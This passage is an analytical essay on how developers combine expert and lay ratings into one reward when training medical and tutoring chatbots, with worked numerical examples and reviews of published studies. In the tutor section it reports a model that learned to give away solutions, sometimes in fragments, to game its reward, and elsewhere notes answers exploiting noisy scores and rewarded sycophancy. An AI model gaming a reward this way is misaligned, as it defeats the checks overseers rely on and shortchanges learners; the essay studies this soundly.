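With only 30 answers per chatbot, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the link between ChatGPT's accuracy and ease of understanding runs from about −0.64 to −0.01. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 such correlations, and eight were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The panels' average ratings were only moderately reliable, at about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lay raters averaged about 25 years old and half were studying for a bachelor's degree, so older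 or less educated patients might have had more trouble with the same answers.

The fuller answers may have been harder to follow because they were longer or used more technical terms. A good editor might fix some of that without removing facts. Where completeness and clarity still conflict, the developer has to decide how much completeness to give up. Coyne would apply his scheme here too and ask whether designers, evidence or a representative public should settle it. For a patient reading about her own medication, it would make more sense to ask her, provided the shorter answer includes a note that there is more to know.

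## Designs that give each dimension to a different group

If physicians rate how complete an answer is and patients rate how clear it is, each answer gets two scores. Training needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine them, and different ways of combining the same scores can favour different answers.

### From two sets of labels to one reward

Suppose a developer is training a chatbot to answer questions about medicines. The procedure has six steps.

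1. Choose the dimensions, such as accuracy and ease of use.
2. Assign each dimension to a group of raters, here accuracy to pharmacists and ease of use to patients.
3. Collect the labels, asking each group only about its own dimension.
4. Train a score for each dimension, using separate reward models or one model with two outputs.
5. Combine the scores into one reward and train the chatbot on it.
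6. Ask new pharmacists and new patients to rate the chatbot's answers, and report the two results separately.

Coyne argues that a better combining rule can't make up for choosing the wrong raters or giving them the wrong instructions. He concedes that a separate process for each dimension takes more computing power. To support the separate processes, he cites work by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which labels for separate aspects of an answer did better than overall labels. That result supports collecting separate labels, but it doesn't show that different groups should provide them.

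Comparisons between pairs of answers determine only the differences between scores, so they can show that pharmacists prefer one answer to another, but not that either is good enough. A developer who wants to require a minimum level of accuracy has to have pharmacists judge answers one at a time, for example by marking each one acceptable or unacceptable. Patients can still compare pairs if their scores only have to rank the answers that pass. If the developer plans to add the two scores together, the size of a difference has to be meaningful on both scales.

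### Three combining rules

A man asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets, and a chatbot drafts three answers. Answer A covers every interaction in clinical language, B explains the main risk in plain words, and C warmly tells him not to worry. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and all the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Accuracy (experts) | Rating (users) | Sum, with weights of 0.3 for experts and 0.7 for users | Accuracy of at least 0.8? |
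|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.565 | Yes |
| B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.780 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.836 | No |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With these weights, it picks C. A *floor* removes every answer below a minimum expert score, then picks the remaining answer that users rate highest. With a floor of 0.8, that is B. *Strict expert priority* picks the answer with the highest expert score and uses the users' ratings only to break ties, so it picks A.

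In the weighted sum, C scores higher than B because its higher user rating outweighs its lower accuracy. C is 0.35 less accurate, which lowers its score by 0.105 (0.3 × 0.35), but its user rating is 0.23 higher, which raises its score by 0.161 (0.7 × 0.23). At these weights, each point of user rating makes up for about 2.3 points of lost accuracy. With an accuracy floor of 0.8, C would lose even if every user gave it a perfect rating.

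Giving experts more weight changes the price but doesn't abolish the trade. If w is the experts' weight and 1 − w the users', the three sums are

- A: 0.40 + 0.55w
- B: 0.75 + 0.10w
- C: 0.98 − 0.48w

C scores highest when w is below about 0.40, B when it is between about 0.40 and 0.78, and A when it is higher. With equal weights, B scores 0.80 and C scores 0.74. An answer as accurate as B that users rated only 0.60 would score 0.725, just below C's score.

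A floor stops high user ratings from making up for accuracy below it, but it also ignores differences in accuracy above it. An answer scoring 0.80 for accuracy and 0.99 with users would rank above one scoring 0.94 and 0.98, despite being 14 points less accurate and only one point higher in user rating. The developer can fix this by applying the floor first and then ranking the answers that pass by a weighted sum. With the weights in the table, the more accurate answer would rank first, with 0.968 to the other's 0.933.

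Strict priority leaves users with almost no influence, because two scores with several decimal places rarely tie. An answer scoring 0.951 for accuracy would beat A even if no user could understand it. Treating small differences as ties would give users more influence, but it can produce a circular ranking. Suppose accuracy scores within 0.1 of each other count as tied, and three answers have accuracy scores and user ratings of (0.95, 0.20), (0.87, 0.50) and (0.79, 0.90). The middle answer beats the most accurate one on user rating, and the least accurate one beats the middle answer on user rating too. But the most accurate answer beats the least accurate one on accuracy, since their scores are 0.16 apart. A reward model can't represent this circular ranking, because it gives each answer a single number.

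Coyne describes another approach, by Ramesh and colleagues (2024), which gives priority to the groups that a model serves worst. A similar rule for single answers would compare each answer's lower score and pick B (0.75, against 0.50 for C and 0.40 for A). This rule treats an accuracy of 0.5 and a user rating of 0.5 as equally bad, though a false statement about a drug, unlike a dull one, can injure someone.

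### Medical evaluations with two panels

Researchers have long divided the judging of medical chatbots between clinicians and lay people, though mostly to evaluate the chatbots. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes Med-PaLM, a version of the general model Flan-PaLM adapted with instructions and example answers from clinicians. Nine clinicians judged answers to 140 consumer health questions on 12 dimensions. Five lay people judged whether the answers addressed the question's intent and how helpful they were. Both panels also rated answers written by other clinicians.

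| Measure | Judges | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | Clinicians | 61.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Omits important information | Clinicians | 47% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Could lead to harm | Clinicians | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | Clinicians | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Helpful | Lay people | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
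| Addresses the question's intent | Lay people | 90.8% | 94.0% | 95.9% |

Almost everything improved except incorrect content, which rose from 16.1% to 18.7%. That rise is about four answers in 140, so it may be chance, but the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is far too large to be chance. The developers suggest that Med-PaLM's longer answers left out less and so had more room for mistakes. A single combined score would have shown a large improvement and hidden this failure.

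The lay panel's five raters hadn't asked the questions, so they were guessing what someone else would find helpful, and only one person rated each answer. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) kept the division between lay and physician raters for the next version, Med-PaLM 2. Lay people found its answers more relevant and helpful than Med-PaLM's, and physicians preferred them to other physicians' answers on several dimensions, including factuality.

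In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE chatbot with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE asks patients about their symptoms before an appointment and suggests possible diagnoses. One hundred patients completed a conversation, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw their doctor or nurse practitioner. The patient and three physicians rated each conversation, but only the physicians judged the quality of the diagnoses and treatment plans.

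Both groups mostly rated the conversations favourably, but on the questions they shared, the physicians tended to be more positive than the patients. Part of that difference could arise because the researchers used the median of three physicians' ratings, which removes a lone dissenter, while each patient gave one rating. If each physician independently approved of 80% of conversations, the median would be favourable for about 90% (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The initials of the eight physicians on the rating panel also match those of eight of the study's authors, who may have wanted AMIE to do well.

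The physicians didn't know whether a diagnosis or plan came from AMIE or from the clinic. Their ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but they rated the clinic's plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues also used a standard that didn't depend on either group's preferences. Eight weeks after the appointment, a panel of internists established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven candidates included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and its top candidate matched in 56%. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. None of these ratings were used to train AMIE, which ran on general Gemini models without medical fine-tuning.

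Experts can also write the criteria and have a machine apply them, as with HealthBench's physician-written criteria. HealthBench is also an evaluation, though a developer could train on the same checks. Under the three-quarters threshold that DeLucia and colleagues used, an answer judged on 20 criteria could pass while missing five, even if one of them was the instruction to call an ambulance. A minimum average still lets good marks on small points offset a serious omission, so the criteria that are most dangerous to miss need a separate minimum.

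### Systems trained on separate scores

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is an early example of training on separate scores. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes two rating tasks. In one, raters chose the best of several replies. In the other, each rater received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained preference reward models on the choices and a rule reward model on the judgements, then used both to train Sparrow. Raters preferred Sparrow's replies to those of simpler versions, and it broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which they tried to make it do so.

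Sparrow had separate scores but not separate groups of experts and users, since recruited participants supplied both kinds of label. Glaese and colleagues showed raters the web excerpt behind a factual reply, which spared them from doing their own research, but acknowledge that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement. They also consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice. This approach takes little expert time, because an expert writes a rule once and people without training can apply it thousands of times. But it works best for crude rules. Almost anyone can see that a chatbot has given financial advice, but judging whether the advice is sound takes a specialist, so a rule that non-specialists can enforce may ban good advice along with bad.

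Google's tutor LearnLM lets the teacher or developer who sets up a lesson define good teaching, because the team found it too hard to define across ages, subjects and cultures (*LearnLM*, 2024). Each training conversation began with an instruction about how to teach, such as a ban on revealing the answer. Raters labelled how closely the replies followed that instruction, and the team trained a reward model on their labels, so the same reply could score differently under different instructions. In Coyne's terms, the raters extended the judgment of whoever wrote the instruction.

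Educators preferred LearnLM to three other models, by an average of 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over the Gemini 1.5 Pro model it was built from, and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures measure strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not win rates. The "learners" in the test conversations were also educators, playing students in 49 scenarios. No actual students helped set the standard or judge the result, and teachers had asked for a tutor that would follow their instructions even when a student tried to get round them. This design gives teachers strict priority over students, which is easier to defend in a classroom, where a student who gets the answer they want tonight may do worse in the exam, than in a chatbot for adults.

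Coyne also discusses *jury learning*, a method that Gordon and colleagues published in 2022. It trains a model to predict how each rater would label something, so the developer can decide afterwards which groups should determine the verdict and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues used it for classifiers, such as one that detects toxic comments. For a chatbot, a developer could use a jury of six pharmacists and six patients, or one jury of pharmacists for accuracy and another of patients for clarity. The method doesn't determine what the proportions should be, but the developer would choose them openly and could change them without collecting new labels, whereas in a pooled reward model they depend on whom the company happened to hire.

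### A tutor with an adjustable penalty

A tutor from ETH Zurich shows what happens when developers change the price of breaking a rule. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to teach mathematics to a simulated student. The reward for a whole conversation was

r = s + (p − 1)λ

where s is the share of attempts in which the student solves the problem afterwards. The value of p is 1 if automated judges accept the teaching and 0 if any of them rejects it, and λ is the penalty for rejection. One set of judges checks whether the tutor gave the solution away, and another checks whether its guidance was helpful.

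Suppose a tutor reveals the solution and the student succeeds every time. In another conversation, the tutor only gives hints and the student succeeds 40% of the time. If rejected conversations are penalized by 0.5, revealing the solution scores 0.5 and hinting scores 0.4, so the tutor is still rewarded more for revealing it. With a penalty of 1, revealing it scores 0. Since the success rate s can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1 or more ensures that no rejected conversation scores above an accepted one.

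The researchers also tried a "hard" version, in which every rejected conversation gets −λ however well the student does. The results below come from 500 new problems.

| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
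| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| 1.0 (hard) | 12.6 | 5.3% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. With a penalty of 1, it still did so in 18.4%, even though the formula never ranks a rejected conversation above an accepted one. This may be partly because training compares eight conversations about the same problem. If the judges reject all eight, the ordinary formula still gives the highest reward to the one the student learned most from, which may be the one in which the tutor revealed most. Under the hard version, all eight earn the same reward, so the tutor can learn only correct formatting from them, which is rewarded separately.

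The hard version gave away few solutions but helped the student little more than the untrained model. Strictness may not fully explain this, because a variant that planned its replies privately raised the student's success by 20.5 points and gave away the solution in only 6.9% of conversations.

Language models played the student and the judges, and no real teachers or students took part. The researchers measured the student's success straight after the conversation. Bastani and colleagues found that real students' marks dropped later, so the first column may overstate learning. The table is better evidence about how a penalty works than about how to teach.

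### Who sets the weights or the floor

The tutor's results can at least narrow the argument over weights. A penalty of 0.75 did better than a penalty of 1.0 on both student success and leaked solutions, so people can reject 1.0 without weighing one against the other. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 lowered student success by 5.3 points and prevented leaks in 64 of every 100 conversations. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.5 lowered success by 4.1 points and prevented leaks in only about five of every 100. People who disagree about how much leaks matter might still agree on the first increase and argue only over the second.

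Training several versions and publishing such a table shows the trade-off, but someone still has to choose a row. Coyne would treat that choice like any other dimension. He notes that any single reward contains a weighting, even if nobody chose it.

Experts have a weaker claim to set the floor than to judge which answers pass it, because the tolerable chance of error depends on what the error would do. A floor of 0.8 may be high enough for a recipe but dangerously low for a drug dose. A developer could set a high floor for errors that could injure someone and none for trivial errors. Users could then adjust the weights on the remaining dimensions for their own answers, but they would have no claim to lower the floor where an error would harm others, such as a child or an animal.

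Stated weights can also be misleading. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training tutors, warns that when developers simply average several rewards, the ones that vary most can dominate training. Suppose that, across the answers to a typical question, user ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30 and accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. With a stated 50–50 split, user ratings still contribute six times as much variation to the total, so they largely decide which answer gets the highest total.

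Dividing each dimension's scores by their spread within each question removes that imbalance but creates another. If three answers are all accurate and their accuracy scores differ by only 0.01, the division inflates those trivial differences until they count as much as a large difference in clarity. Using a fixed scale for the whole dataset avoids this. So does setting a minimum accuracy score, because differences in accuracy no longer matter among answers that meet it.

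### Keeping raters to their own dimension

A pharmacist might give a badly written answer a lower accuracy score, much as tone swayed the crowd raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

One remedy is to remove the features a group isn't supposed to judge. To hide the source in the AMIE study, Brodeur and colleagues had a language model rewrite the treatment plans from the chatbot and the clinic in one template, and they cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length. This seems to have worked fairly well, since the physicians guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A developer could use the same method to strip out warmth and formatting before pharmacists check the facts. The rewriting can introduce errors, so people need to compare samples with the originals, as the AMIE team did with 270 of them.

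If pharmacists check the answers first and patients see only those that pass, a confident tone can no longer lead a patient to choose a dangerous answer. The patients' scores would then be reliable only for answers that pass the check. The chatbot will also write bad answers during training, so the floor has to stay in place.

Raters also need a way to decline a question. Patients in the AMIE study could say that they couldn't rate something or that it didn't apply, and more than 20% did so on questions such as whether the treatment plan was appropriate. Some chose that option because AMIE hadn't offered them a plan. Without it, they would have had to give a rating, and a reward model would have treated that rating as an opinion.

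### Answers that exploit the weaker score

Training reinforces answers that score highly, including those whose scores are too high. Expert labels cost more, so the accuracy score will often be trained on fewer of them and have larger errors. Suppose an answer should score 0.75 for accuracy, and the trained score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The answer has a 16% chance of passing a floor of 0.8. If the chatbot writes ten such answers and the errors are independent, at least one will pass about 82% of the time. Training will then make answers like that one more common, especially if users love them.

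Raising the floor to 0.9 would stop nearly all of these answers, but it would also stop 84% of those that should score 0.85. More expert labels would reduce the errors. They would help most on answers that the current chatbot writes and that barely pass, because training has steered the chatbot toward those answers. Glaese and colleagues used a similar cycle, collecting new ratings of answers from improved versions of Sparrow and using those ratings to improve it again.

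Another defence is to require several judges to agree. The mathematics tutor had to satisfy four verdicts, two on leaked solutions and two on helpfulness. This requirement can reject more good conversations. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a good conversation, 34% of good conversations would fail (1 − 0.9⁴). The four verdicts also came from the same language model, so they probably shared some blind spots. After training, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore measured leaks with a judge from a different family of models. They noticed that tutors trained with low penalties gave the solution away in fragments, for example by asking "2+3=?", even when instructed not to.

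The same precaution applies to human judges. If the pharmacists who labelled the training data also check the finished chatbot, they will miss whatever they missed when labelling.

### Scores that depend on a user's profile

Giving the reward model a profile of the person asking would keep the user score from simply reflecting the majority's preferences, but most of a profile is irrelevant to any particular question.

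*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 invented users. Each profile combined about 200 statements of values, drawn from a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, with four style preferences, such as a liking for short or warm replies. The study gave six models (two reward models and four general language models acting as judges) a profile and two answers, and asked them to pick the answer that suited the user.

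With no information about the user, the best model picked the right answer 42% of the time. Accuracy rose to almost 75% with the full profile and above 99% with only the relevant value and style. The last figure is so high partly because the researchers had kept only conversations in which another model, GPT-4.1, chose perfectly when it saw the relevant information alone, which excluded the hard cases. The drop to 75% is more informative because it shows that the same easy choices become difficult when the relevant lines are mixed with 200 others. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation faces a similar problem. Selecting the relevant facts before scoring might help, but the selection could also be wrong.

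The reward models tended to follow a user's preferred style over the user's values when the two favored different answers. Suppose a patient's profile says she wants short replies and would rather feel well than live as long as possible. A reward model with this bias might choose a short answer that puts survival first over a longer one that puts comfort first, though most patients in her position would presumably mind the wrong priority more than a few extra sentences. Separate scores for style and values would let the developer see the conflict and decide which should take priority. Without any profile, the models also leaned towards secular values and long, confident answers, so leaving the profile out isn't neutral.

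The answers and profiles are synthetic, and no real users confirmed that they wanted the answers treated as right. Ghate and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit because real conversations are messier.

A user's profile should affect the two scores differently. The user score can depend on everything the person has said about how they like to read and what they want from life. The accuracy score should depend on facts such as an allergy or kidney disease, because these change which advice is safe, but not on the person's beliefs about medicine. Otherwise, an answer saying that antibiotics cure colds would get a higher accuracy score when the patient already believed it, and the developer would be rewarding the sycophancy that this score is meant to prevent.

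### Comparing models trained on each group's labels

None of the projects described here trained one model on experts' labels and another on users' labels for the same questions, then asked both groups to judge the results. Two come close. Han and colleagues varied how much users' hearts counted in training, but their annotators weren't specialists and a heart is a poor record of what a user wanted. After training on clinicians' example answers, Med-PaLM gave answers that lay people found more helpful and clinicians found safer. This suggests that expert guidance can please both groups when a model starts out weak, but no model was trained on lay people's examples for comparison.

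A direct test would need at least three versions of the same chatbot. One would learn from specialists' overall preferences, one from the preferences of the people who asked the questions, and one from separate scores with a floor. New specialists and new users would rate all three without knowing which was which, and the researchers would track what happened to people who acted on the advice.

The researchers would also have to decide whether to give each version the same number of labels or the same budget. If a specialist's label costs £10 and a user's costs 10p, the same budget buys 100 times as many user labels. Using equal numbers of labels would test whose judgments are more useful per label, while using equal budgets would test which labels a developer should buy.
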